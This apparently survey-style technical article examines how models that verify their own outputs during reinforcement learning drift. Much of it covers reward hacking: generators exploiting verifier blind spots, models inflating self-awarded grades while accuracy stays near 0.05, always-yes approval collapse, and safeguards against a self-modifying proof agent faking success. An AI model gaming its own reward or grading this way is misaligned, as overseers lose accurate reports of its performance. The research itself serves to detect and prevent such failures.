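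As with DeepSeek's 64 passes, repeated checks help less when they tend to miss the same errors, and He and colleagues give a formula for this. If each check is wrong with probability $\epsilon$ and the errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average of $M$ checks is

$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{M}\big[1+(M-1)\rho\big]$$

A single check that is wrong 20% of the time has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Averaging 16 such checks reduces this to 10 points if their errors are independent, but only to 29 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

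### What happens in longer runs

CoVerRL trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model for 234 steps, or two passes through its training problems. Reward accuracy stayed above 90% for that model but averaged only 88% for the largest one. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises methods of this kind for not examining how pseudo-labels degrade during training. Pan and colleagues did track CoVerRL's labels, but not for long enough to show whether their quality lasts. The model that answered 0 to unrelated questions did so at step 846. It trained on different data and had no verifier, so CoVerRL might avoid that failure or only delay it.

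About half of the wrong majority answers still passed CoVerRL's filter at the end. Over more rounds, those errors could become more common and harder to reject, as happened with the image judge that learned from its own labels.

The models were small too, with at most 7 billion parameters in CoVerRL and 9 billion in Sci-CoE. Sci-CoE's largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 81.3% to 79.3% on GPQA-Diamond after the unlabelled stage. The Sci-CoE paper suggests that the training questions were too easy for it.

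## How can a generator and its verifier go wrong together?

In CoVerRL, the generator earned rewards for wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Such errors are one cause of joint drift, in which scores rise but quality doesn't. The table lists four ways this drift can arise, and more than one can occur at once.

| Route | What changes | Possible with a separate, frozen verifier? |
|---|---|---|
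| Blind spots | The generator shifts towards wrong answers that the verifier accepts | Yes |
| Leniency | The verifier starts approving answers it used to reject | No |
| Staleness | The generator's answers become unlike those the verifier learned to judge | Yes |
| Common errors | Nothing at first, because both models have the same mistake from the start | Yes, if they descend from the same model |

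Blind spots and staleness are easy to confuse. A verifier with a blind spot accepts some kind of wrong answer from the start, and the generator shifts towards such answers because they earn a reward. A stale verifier is scoring unfamiliar answers, so it may reject good ones as well as accept bad ones. The frozen image judge in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* had both problems. As the generator changed, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and an outside panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

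Updating the verifier keeps it from going stale but can make it lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes experiments that reward a model for confidence in its own answers. In one, the generator exploited a frozen scorer by about step 100, while a scorer that changed with the generator held up for 150 steps. Rewards of the same kind collapsed in longer runs in other experiments.

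A generator and its verifier can share errors even without drift. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) note in *Soft-SVeRL* that the answers a model produces most easily may also be the ones it judges with the most misplaced confidence. A verifier can therefore do well on a held-out test and still be unreliable on its own generator's outputs. The consensus trap is the extreme case, because the "verifier" is only the generator's most frequent answer. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove that, in a simplified model, encouraging varied answers without favouring any of them can keep the right answer from disappearing but can't correct a wrong majority.

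### Two ways to raise a self-awarded reward

Leniency needs a closer look, because ordinary training can produce it without any flaw in the verifier to exploit. Suppose one model with parameters $\theta$ does both jobs. It writes answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and approves that answer with probability $R_\theta(x,y)$. If approval is the reward, the expected reward is

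$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R_\theta(x,y)$$

Both factors depend on $\theta$, so the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\sum_y R_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}_{\text{generation term}} + \underbrace{\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla R_\theta(x,y)}_{\text{approval term}}$$

The generation term makes the model write more of the answers it approves, which improves the outputs if the approvals are correct. The approval term makes the model approve more of the answers it already writes, whether they are right or wrong. With a separate verifier, $R$ does not depend on the generator's parameters, so the approval term is zero.

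Suppose the model answers 60% of questions correctly and approves 95% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Its measured reward is $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.61$. The table compares this model with a more lenient one that answers less accurately, and with one that answers perfectly and has the same approval rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Measured reward | Accuracy of approved answers |
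|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 95% | 10% | 0.61 | 93% |
| More lenient | 50% | 99% | 90% | 0.945 | 52% |
| Perfect answers | 100% | 95% | 10% | 0.95 | 100% |

The lenient model is worse at answering and nearly useless as a filter, yet it earns almost as much reward as the model that never makes a mistake. Anyone watching only the reward would think the two were equally successful.

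Leniency also weakens the incentive to answer well. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raises reward by the difference between the approval rates for correct and wrong answers, which is 0.85 points for the starting model and only 0.09 for the lenient one. For the lenient model, approving one more percentage point of its wrong answers adds 0.5 points, so its easiest way to increase reward is to become even more lenient.

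### A model that grades itself

Training can apply the approval term directly by treating the model's verdict as one of its actions and reinforcing it. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model performed a task and then graded its answer from 0 to 1. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, called "honest", the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of the answer's quality.

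When Llama's own grade was its reward, its average reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. A control model trained on the outside measure, with no self-grading step, reached an accuracy of about 0.20. The measure for summaries is word overlap with a reference summary, so even good summaries score well below 1.

Much of the inflated grading was ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, grades were about 0.55 above accuracy in the honest condition and about 0.92 above it when the grade was the reward, so the reward added roughly 0.37. Inflation was much smaller on film reviews (about 0.20), where right and wrong are clearer. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the sums right, so a model can learn a task and exploit its own grading at the same time. Each run lasted only 500 rounds over 100 examples, and the grade was unusually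 easy to manipulate.

### Why removing the approval term is not enough

An obvious precaution is to treat the reward as a fixed number when calculating the update, a technique called stop-gradient. GRPO normally does this, and it removes the approval term from the calculation. The update still changes $\theta$, however, and the verifier uses the same $\theta$. If $g_{\text{gen}}$ and $g_{\text{app}}$ are the generation and approval terms, a small step of size $\eta$ along $g_{\text{gen}}$ alone changes the expected reward by about

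$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\lVert g_{\text{gen}}\rVert^2 + \eta\; g_{\text{gen}} \cdot g_{\text{app}}$$

The product $g_{\text{gen}} \cdot g_{\text{app}}$ is the side effect of generator training on approval. It is positive when learning to write certain answers also makes the model more likely to approve its own work, and negative when it makes the model stricter. It is zero only if the two gradients happen to be perpendicular or the update changes none of the parameters the verifier uses.

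A shared update could improve the verifier's judgement, but it does harm if it makes the verifier worse at ranking good answers above bad ones. This happened to the image generator's shared judge, while a frozen judge kept its ability because it was not updated.

### Always-yes collapse in Soft-SVeRL

Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere studied leniency in a language model that learned to follow instructions. A typical prompt might ask for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". Before training, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. The verifier answered each question about a response, and the reward depended on the share of items that passed.

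This task suits the experiment because software can check its requirements. The researchers trained Cohere's Command R7B with only the language model's judgements as reward, then tested it on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rule-based checks. When the model verified its own responses without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps.

Dash and colleagues call this failure always-yes collapse, because the verifier comes to approve nearly every item. RL Tango's verifier had the opposite failure and learned to reject everything. Always-yes collapse is hard to escape, because the model learns nothing under GRPO from a group in which every response gets full marks.

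Their remedy, Soft-SVeRL, has the verifier judge each item several times and average the votes, which reduces noise. It then trains the model on three objectives at once:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}} + \lambda_v\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}} - \lambda_p\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$$

$\mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}$ is the generator's checklist reward, and $\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}$ rewards the verifier for matching the labels on a set of examples. Some are "gold" examples with known labels. The others are replayed outputs from the current run, which the verifier labels by its own votes. An item becomes a positive example if at least 75% of the votes are yes and a negative one if at most 37.5% are. With eight votes, a positive needs six or more and a negative three or fewer, and the method ignores items with four or five. If the verifier unanimously approves an error, that error therefore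 enters its training data as a correct example, and only the gold examples can correct this.

$\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$ is a penalty on approvals. Its justification starts from a generator that has fully adapted to the verifier, so that it writes each answer with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ limits how far the generator moves from it. If $\pi^*$ is this generator and $y^+$ is a response known to be good, changing the verifier affects the probability of $y^+$ as follows:

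$$\nabla \log \pi^*(y^+ \mid x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla R(x,y^+) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi^*}\big[\nabla R(x,y')\big]\Big)$$

To make good responses more likely, the verifier should approve more of the known good ones and fewer of those the generator typically writes. The labelled positive examples train it to do the first. Penalising every current output would also suppress good responses, so Soft-SVeRL penalises only responses that fail at least one checklist item, and within those responses, only the items that received at least one yes vote.

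When a response meets four requirements and fails a fifth, this selection rule penalises the four correct approvals as well, which may be why a strong penalty worked worse than a weak one. The rule also selects nothing if the verifier passes every item of every response, so the penalty can't reverse a complete collapse, though it can help prevent one.

The table compares the self-verifying runs with runs that used separate verifiers, including OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The runs had different numbers of training steps.

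| Verifier during training | Steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| Same model, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Same model, gold examples, 3 votes, strong penalty | 100 | 74.8% |
| Same model, gold examples, 3 votes, weak penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| Same model, gold and replayed examples, 3 votes | 100 | 76.3% |
| Same model, gold and replayed examples, 8 votes | 100 | 77.0% |
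| Separate verifier: the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| Separate verifier: GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| Separate verifier: GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| Separate verifier: GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.2% |
| Separate verifier: GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0% |
| Rule-based software | 500 | 88.9% |

The safeguards turned a large loss into a gain of about three points, or roughly 17 prompts. Each single addition gained only about four prompts, and the researchers report each setting at its best learning rate, so the ranking of the safeguards is uncertain. The protected runs were only a quarter as long as the run that collapsed, so they show that the safeguards help early in training but don't rule out a slower collapse later.

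Using the starting model as a separate verifier did not raise the score, so the larger verifiers' gains must come mainly from better judgement rather than from separation itself. Even so, GPT-OSS-120B approved 29% of the requirements that the starting model's responses had failed. A verifier that makes many errors can still train a generator well, at least for 500 steps, if training can't make those errors more common.

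Soft-SVeRL is also less self-contained than its name suggests, because it needs gold labels and checklists from a stronger model. When the starting model wrote the checklists instead, the score with GPT-OSS-20B as verifier fell from 82.4% to 75.1%. So errors can come from the checklists as well as from the checking.

### How an accepted error spreads between questions

Because a model uses the same parameters for every question, learning to give a wrong answer to one can also make it more likely to give that answer to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a setting small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. They trained a tiny transformer to multiply single digits, with 64 questions and 100 possible two-digit answers. The verifier, a fixed program, accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each question. The researchers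 varied how many questions had the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the false accept rate constant.

Their explanation follows from how reinforcement learning uses an average reward as its baseline. Let $V$ be the share of the generator's answers that the verifier passes, and $u$ the share of questions on which it accepts a particular wrong answer. Where the verifier accepts that answer, its advantage is $1-V$. Where the verifier rejects it, its advantage is $-V$. If the generator is equally likely to give the answer to every question, and each question influences the others equally, the overall push is proportional to

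$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

A wrong answer accepted on 30% of questions therefore becomes more likely while the pass rate is 20%, and less likely once it reaches 60%. A wrong answer accepted on every question has $u=1$ and always becomes more likely. Learned judges do make errors like this. Li and colleagues cite work in which judges accepted non-word symbols and generic opening phrases as answers.

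Before reinforcement learning, an average of 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one question. When it accepted the same wrong answer on every question, the average rose to 16.0%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and half of them ended below the starting level. With GRPO, the increase in this second case was about 66 percentage points. When every question had its own copy of the network, the number of questions sharing an error made almost no difference, which is strong evidence that shared parameters cause the effect.

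The size of the training steps also mattered. At the two highest learning rates with the main optimiser, errors that worked on a single question became more common too. The formula covers only one influence on the generator, and the researchers found others about as large.

The number of errors a verifier makes can be a poor guide to the damage they will do. Li and colleagues started with a verifier that accepted one universal wrong answer and 64 scattered ones, then compared two repairs that each removed 64 false accepts. After training, accuracy was 98.7% with the universal error removed and 90.9% with the scattered ones removed. At a higher learning rate, the difference was 38 points. The verifier's average reward was at least 0.973 in all these runs, so it did not reveal the damage. The network had only about 100,000 parameters and the researchers planted the errors, so the sizes of these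 effects may not carry over to language models.

Majority-vote training has a related problem, and there a larger training set can make things worse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analyses a model in which each question gradually settles on its own answer while a shared tendency pushes all the questions in the same direction. With $N$ questions, each one settles at a rate proportional to $1/N$, but the shared tendency grows at a rate that does not depend on $N$. Beyond a critical number of questions, the shared tendency wins:

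$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the coupling strength between questions, $\delta$ is the random noise that starts the shared tendency, and $G$ is smaller when the model starts out more confident. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to a quarter. In experiments with a small transformer, removing the shared direction from the updates prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

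## What outside evidence keeps a co-trained verifier accurate?

Penalties on approval and changes to the update can slow joint drift, but they can't show a model which of its answers are wrong. That takes an anchor, meaning a label or score from a source outside the trained pair. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks sources of evidence from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, tests and other results of running code, learned judges, and a model's assessment of its own work. The less reliable sources cover more tasks. The table follows this order and adds expert labels, which the survey doesn't rank.

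| Anchor | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Whether every step of a formal proof is valid | The formal statement may differ from the original problem |
| Rules, answer keys and tests | Game results, final answers, a program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Flawed reasoning and untested inputs get through |
| Expert labels | Almost any work that a person can assess | Experts are slow and expensive, and they miss errors |
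| Separate learned judge | Almost any output, at low cost | The judge has blind spots that a generator can exploit |

Expert labels rank above learned judges because the judges mostly learn from people. According to the survey, language models used as judges agree with people about 80% of the time, and they tend to favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves. Chen and colleagues also observe that systems with more reliable evidence have improved more, but they describe this as a pattern in the literature and did not measure it.

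### Self-critique with no outside evidence

A model's own assessment ranks lowest. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested self-assessment by asking three small commercial models to improve their own answers ten times in a row. The 144 sequences covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of them, the model received one outside check at the third attempt, such as a calculation or a verified fact.

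Without the check, the edit distance between successive drafts, roughly the share of the text that changed, fell 55%, from 0.193 in the early rounds to 0.087 in the later ones. With the check, it rose 28%, from 0.148 to 0.190.

These figures measure how much the text changed, and a model that has found the right answer should also stop changing it. The stronger evidence is that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly when the models had only their own criticism. The reported results don't show whether the outside check made the answers more accurate, and almost any new information in the prompt would probably cause some rewriting. DeVilling also didn't train the models, so their ability to judge didn't change.

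### A verifier inside an image generator

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* provides the most detailed test of anchors during training. It studies models that both draw images and answer questions about them, and uses the part that understands images as the verifier. The verifier reads each image in the compressed form in which the model draws it, which avoids the computation needed to turn every image into pixels for a separate judge. The reward is the score the verifier gives to "Yes" when judging whether the image matches the prompt.

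The researchers trained Scale-RAE, a generator with about 3.9 billion parameters, for 2,000 steps with a version of GRPO, under two conditions that differed only in the verifier. The frozen verifier kept its original parameters, while the shared verifier used the parameters that generator training was changing. A stop-gradient kept training from raising the verifier's score directly, so the shared verifier could change only as a side effect of training the generator.

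They repeated both conditions with a control reward, which measured how well the model could remove noise from its own images, not whether the images matched the prompt. They ran each of the four conditions five times. The table shows changes from the starting model's scores, which were 49.5 out of 100 on GenEval and 76.9 out of 100 on DPG-Bench. Both benchmarks measure how well images match their prompts.

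| Reward | Verifier | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Variety of images (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | Frozen | −7.6 | −3.0 | 0.91 |
| Match with the prompt | Shared | −9.4 | −3.9 | 0.85 |
| Noise removal | Frozen | −0.3 | – | 0.60 |
| Noise removal | Shared | −0.2 | – | 0.56 |

With the prompt-matching reward, the verifier's scores rose while the images matched their prompts less well. This happened even when the verifier was frozen, so changes in the verifier can't be the only cause. The noise-removal reward made the images less varied but barely affected the benchmarks, which makes it unlikely that the decline was a general side effect of reinforcement learning.

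Three raters compared images for 100 prompts without knowing which model had generated them. When they had a preference, they judged the starting model's image more faithful to the prompt in 68% of comparisons with the frozen condition and 74% with the shared one. They saw no clear difference in visual quality. The most common faults were wrong actions or poses and wrong spatial relations, so a monitor that checked only for distorted images would have missed most of them.

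### What freezing and sharing did to the verifier

The shared condition lost only 1.8 points more on GenEval than the frozen one, a small gap given the standard error of 1.35 points on the starting model's score. A fixed test gives better evidence that sharing damaged the verifier. Before training, the researchers collected 300 prompts, each with one image that matched it and one that didn't. They measured how often the verifier scored the matching image higher, where guessing would give 0.5.

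The shared verifier's score fell from 0.812 to 0.630, so it lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. All five runs ended between 0.610 and 0.669. The loss was greatest for images that almost matched the prompt, where the verifier ended at 0.585.

The frozen verifier's score on the fixed test stayed at 0.812 because neither the verifier nor the test images changed. But its agreement with an outside panel of three separate models that predict which images people prefer fell from 0.76 to 0.18, which showed that it had become stale. A fixed test can reveal damage to a verifier but not staleness, because the test images stay the same while the generator's images change. Cooper's frozen reward model had the same problem when it scored well on a benchmark and then failed in training.

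Retraining the verifier on recent images every 2,000 steps did not solve this, because the verifier supplied its own labels. Each retraining helped less than the one before, and agreement with the panel fell again within every round.

### A locked verifier with occasional outside scores

The researchers' repair combines a verifier that training can't alter with a small number of scores from the panel:

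1. For the first 250 steps, the verifier shares the generator's parameters so that it can follow early changes. Training then saves a copy and uses this locked copy as the verifier.
2. The locked verifier scores each image at four levels of added noise. An image has to match its prompt even when noise partly hides it, which makes the verifier harder to exploit.
3. A controller compares the locked verifier's score for each finished image with the score from the current shared parameters. The difference $h$ is large when training has made the shared version more generous. If the differences are unusually large for the whole group, the panel scores the three images with the largest $h$.
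4. The panel's scores replace the verifier's for those three images and help correct the scores of the others.

The final reward for an image is

$$y = \begin{cases} \tilde{a} & \text{if the panel scored the image} \\ \tilde{s} + b_0 + b_1 h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\tilde{a}$ is the panel's score and $\tilde{s}$ the locked verifier's, both on a common scale. The controller estimates $b_0$ and $b_1$ from the images that have both scores. If $b_0$ is 0 and $b_1$ is −0.5, for example, an image with an $h$ of 0.8 loses 0.4 from its reward. In training, $b_1$ stayed negative, so the most inflated images lost the most. Each step produces 12 images, so having the panel score three of them on one step in four covers one image in 16.

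The table compares this full method with simpler versions.

| Source of reward | Images the panel or judge scored | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 49.5 | 76.9 | – |
| Locked verifier | None | 44.9 | 74.5 | 2.51 |
| Locked verifier and panel | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 78.3 | 2.64 |
| Locked verifier and panel | 1 in 4 | 53.1 | 78.0 | – |
| Panel only | All | 51.5 | 77.8 | 7.43 |
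| Separate 7B vision-language judge only | All | 56.0 | 79.0 | 10.38 |
| Full method | 1 in 64 | 53.5 | 78.0 | – |
| Full method | 1 in 32 | 57.5 | 80.1 | 2.72 |
| Full method | 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 81.3 | 2.91 |
| Full method | 1 in 4 | 58.4 | 80.1 | – |

Sharing had widened the gap between the verifier's scores and the panel's, and locking the verifier removed 89% of that increase. But the locked verifier still had blind spots, and the generator still got worse. Adding outside scores for one image in 16 raised GenEval by 9.5 points. Scoring at several noise levels added another 4.1 points, and the controller added 1.7. The controller helped more when outside scores were scarce, beating a fixed schedule by 3.4 points at one image in 64.

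Penalizing the generator for moving away from its starting point was not a substitute for anchoring. The researchers tried six penalty strengths with five runs each, and none of the 30 runs both matched the anchored version's learning and kept the panel's score from falling.

The repair also worked on Show-o2, a smaller generator with a different design. Its GenEval score fell from 73.0 to 69.4 with only a locked verifier, but rose to 79.2 with the full method and one image in 16.

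### When the anchor is a learned model

The panel's models learned to predict human preferences, so the panel can be wrong too. It preferred the same image as the majority on 75.9% of the prompts where human raters had a clear majority. The panel still helps keep the verifier accurate because the generator can't change it and because the panel's errors probably differ from the verifier's.

More outside scoring was not always better. When the panel scored every image, its own average score rose by 1.39 on a standardised scale, but GenEval rose by only 2 points. With the full method, in which the panel scored one image in 16, the panel's score rose by 0.34 and GenEval by 10.7 points. This fits a well-known finding, also described in the survey by Chen and colleagues, that true quality first rises and then falls as a generator optimises a learned reward.

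The evidence for that explanation is incomplete. The panel-only run also removed the verifier's reward for matching the prompt, which may have lowered the score by itself. The drop from 54.4 at one image in 16 to 53.1 at one in four is only about as large as the standard errors of the two scores.

The benchmarks and human ratings are better evidence that the repair worked than the panel's own measure of quality, because the panel also supplied the anchors. When raters had a preference in the final human comparison, they judged the full method's images more faithful than those of the generator trained with the vision-language judge 61% of the time (uncertainty range 52% to 70%).

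The best amount of outside evidence for other tasks is unknown, and Chen and colleagues say nobody has established the minimum needed to prevent collapse. One image in 16 worked for two small image generators over 2,000 steps. Systems that check written work use different anchors, such as the gold examples in Soft-SVeRL and the expert marks behind DeepSeek's automatic proof labels. Errors in written work may also be much harder for a learned judge to catch.

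### What a formal proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A generator can't get it to accept an invalid step, so training against the kernel doesn't change the standard for a valid proof.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, combines Lean with a search like AlphaZero's. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that people rarely write problems in Lean because it takes so long, so a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million ordinary problems into Lean. AlphaProof's general training set contained 80 million formal problems. When it faces a hard new problem, AlphaProof also trains on variants of that problem that it creates. TTRL also trains on the problems it has to solve, but it uses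 a majority vote instead of Lean, so a popular mistake can earn a reward in TTRL but not in AlphaProof.

AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two later systems solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam contest in Lean, and that two have formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Research mathematics can still take a lot of human help. In one project, a mathematician guided a system for ten days to formalise a single result in mathematical physics.

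Formal checking eliminates hallucinations in the steps of a proof, but Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. The claim in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* that formal checking completely eliminates hallucinations is therefore too broad. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so $3 - 5 = 0$, and a translator who forgets this can turn a hard problem into an easy or false one. If a translation accidentally requires a number to be both above 5 and below 3, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about that number, because no such number exists.

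Such mistakes occur even in standard tests. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes an audit of miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems. The auditors, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, found systematic differences between the Lean statements and the problems those statements were meant to express.

A faulty translation of a problem into Lean does little harm during training, because a proof of the wrong statement is still a valid proof to learn from. It matters when someone wants an answer to the original problem. It could also matter if the same model wrote the translations and was rewarded for proving them, because it could learn to write easier statements. Lean would still accept every proof, even as the translations drifted from the original problems.

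### An agent that rewrites everything except its checker

In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far an agent can change itself when its checker stays fixed. The agent uses a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to write Lean proofs. The model's parameters never change, but the agent can rewrite its own prompts, tools and problem-solving procedure. It cannot edit Lean or the scoring software.

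To keep the agent from faking a success, the scoring software ignores the agent's report and rechecks each proof against the original statement. It rejects proofs that introduce new top-level commands, which could substitute an easier theorem. It also rejects proofs that use "sorry" or "admit", which make Lean accept an unfinished proof. The agent's code runs in a separate process, and the software reverses or rejects any change to protected files.

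The training problems change along with the agent. The system can replace a problem that every agent in a generation solves, and it moves to a harder level once the best agent solves at least 70% of the problems at the current level. The system then tests the best agent on the new problems to estimate how much harder they are. If the agent's score falls from 40% to 32%, for example, the system multiplies later scores by 1.25.

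After 15 generations of training on changing problems, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 miniF2F problems that it had not trained on, compared with 12.7% for the original agent. The best agent from a run with fixed training problems solved 32.0%. This comparison favours the changing problems, since the researchers tested nine agents from that run and only two from the fixed-problem run. They also did only one run of each kind. Progress was uneven, and the agent they tested from the ninth generation solved only 11.9%, less than the original.

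Lean had checked that agent's training successes too. A formal checker guarantees that each success is real, but not that the training problems measure general skill, so the held-out test was still necessary. Several of the later agents also relied on Lean's "native_decide" command, which accepts the result of running compiled code. The guarantee for those proofs depends on Lean's compiler as well as its small kernel.

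### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

Even a formal checker can't provide a complete test of self-improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a gate that decides whether to replace a program with a proposed new version, and that must always finish with a yes or no. The gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. The paper proves that no gate can be both for all possible programs.

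Suppose a program is good if it outputs 1 and bad if it outputs 0, and the current program $p$ is bad. Let $V(p,q)$ be the gate's answer. A standard theorem about programs that refer to their own code allows someone to write a $q$ that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the gate expects:

$$\text{output of } q = 1 - V(p,q)$$

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ is bad and the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ is good and the gate isn't complete. Hiding the gate's code makes such a program harder to find, but the program still exists. Adding randomness doesn't help either, even if the gate only has to be right two-thirds of the time.

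A gate can easily be sound if it rejects every update, or complete if it accepts every update. A more useful gate would accept an update only with a formal proof that it is an improvement. That gate is sound, but it rejects infinitely many real improvements that have no such proof.

The theorem covers every possible program, so it doesn't show that ordinary verifiers fail often. Limiting the task restores both guarantees. If the gate checks a fixed number of proposals and runs each for a limited time, it can try them all and accept one that scores better. The trick above then fails because a program that runs the whole gate inside itself can't finish in time.

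These guarantees apply only to the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues show that the true score can fall while the score within the limit rises. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly to finish any within the limit. It scores 0, but its true score is 10. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task and wrong on another, so the gate accepts it. After five updates, the program scores 5 within the limit, and its true score has fallen to 5.

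Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger limit, which would expose the lost tasks. Their theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, so they neither rule out human oversight nor prove that it works. Moser and colleagues also leave open how fast the true score can fall if the system proposing the updates learns when the larger evaluations happen.

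## Does the verifier stay ahead over successive rounds?

The larger evaluations that Moser and colleagues recommend would show whether a system is still improving, but checking whether its verifier is still ahead of its generator takes several measurements after every round of training.

### What to measure after each round

Developers need four results from each round:

1. The generator's accuracy on held-out questions, scored against ground truth that plays no part in training.
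2. The share of right answers the verifier accepts among the generator's current outputs and, separately, its false accept rate on them.
3. The same two rates on a fixed set of answers that the developers collected before training.
4. The gap and the relative gap.

The RISE results showed that a verifier's overall accuracy depends on how often the generator is right. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy of a verifier that always gives the more common verdict.

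Testing the verifier on a fixed set can reveal damage to it but not staleness, as the frozen image judge showed. Results on current outputs get worse when the verifier is stale, but also when the remaining errors become subtler.

Developers can separate changes in the verifier from changes in the answers by saving the verifier and the generator after each round and testing every saved verifier on every saved generator's answers. If the first verifier does worse on third-round answers than on first-round ones, the answers have become harder for it to judge. If the third verifier beats the first on the same answers, training has improved the verifier.

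The false accept rate becomes harder to measure as the generator improves. Among 1,000 answers from a generator with 40% accuracy, 600 are wrong, which is enough to estimate a false accept rate of 50% with a standard error of 2 points. At 98% accuracy, only 20 are wrong, and the standard error rises to 11 points. Developers need many more answers, or harder questions, to collect enough errors.

The table shows how to read some common combinations.

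| Generator's accuracy | False accepts, current outputs | False accepts, fixed set | Gap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady or lower | Steady or lower | Clearly positive | Real progress |
| Levels off | Higher | Steady | Shrinks | Staleness, or a blind spot that the generator exploits |
| Levels off or falls | Higher | Higher | Shrinks | Growing leniency |
| Close to 100% | Uncertain, since few answers are wrong | Steady | Near zero | A task nearly solved |
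| Falls | Steady | Steady | Widens | The generator is forgetting |

The share of right answers the verifier accepts helps with the second row, because a fall in that share suggests staleness rather than a blind spot.

### Why a shrinking gap can mean success or failure

Suppose two models both start at 60% accuracy, and 72% of the answers their verifiers accept are right. After several rounds, the first model reaches 98% accuracy, and 99% of its accepted answers are right. The second reaches only 65%, and 66% of its accepted answers are right. The gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on accepted answers has fallen from 12 points to 1 in both cases, but the first model has almost solved the task, while the second model's verifier barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

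The relative gap differs between the two models. If all questions are equally hard, it starts at 30% for both, then rises to 50% for the first and falls to 3% for the second. But calculating it requires ground truth. A developer who saw only the verifier's approvals might see almost everything pass in both cases.

Adding up the gaps also shows how much of a model's progress came from verification. Let $f_t$ be the model at round $t$, $g_t$ its verifier, and $\varepsilon$ the most accuracy that training loses when it tries to reproduce the filtered answers. Song and colleagues show that each round then gains at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. Over $T$ rounds this gives

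$$J(f_T) - J(f_0) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \text{gap}(f_t, g_t) - T\varepsilon$$

Once the gap reaches zero, further rounds are not guaranteed to improve accuracy. If accuracy rises by much more than the sum of the gaps, something else is responsible, such as the formatting gains described earlier.

### How fast the gap closed in repeated self-improvement

Song and colleagues tracked the gap itself over several rounds. Besides sudoku and trivia, they tested models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and on 5,000 harder ones from a benchmark called MATH. In the single-round tests, each model wrote 128 answers to every question and checked each answer once. They compared four types of verifier:

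- In multiple choice, the score is the probability the model gives to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect".
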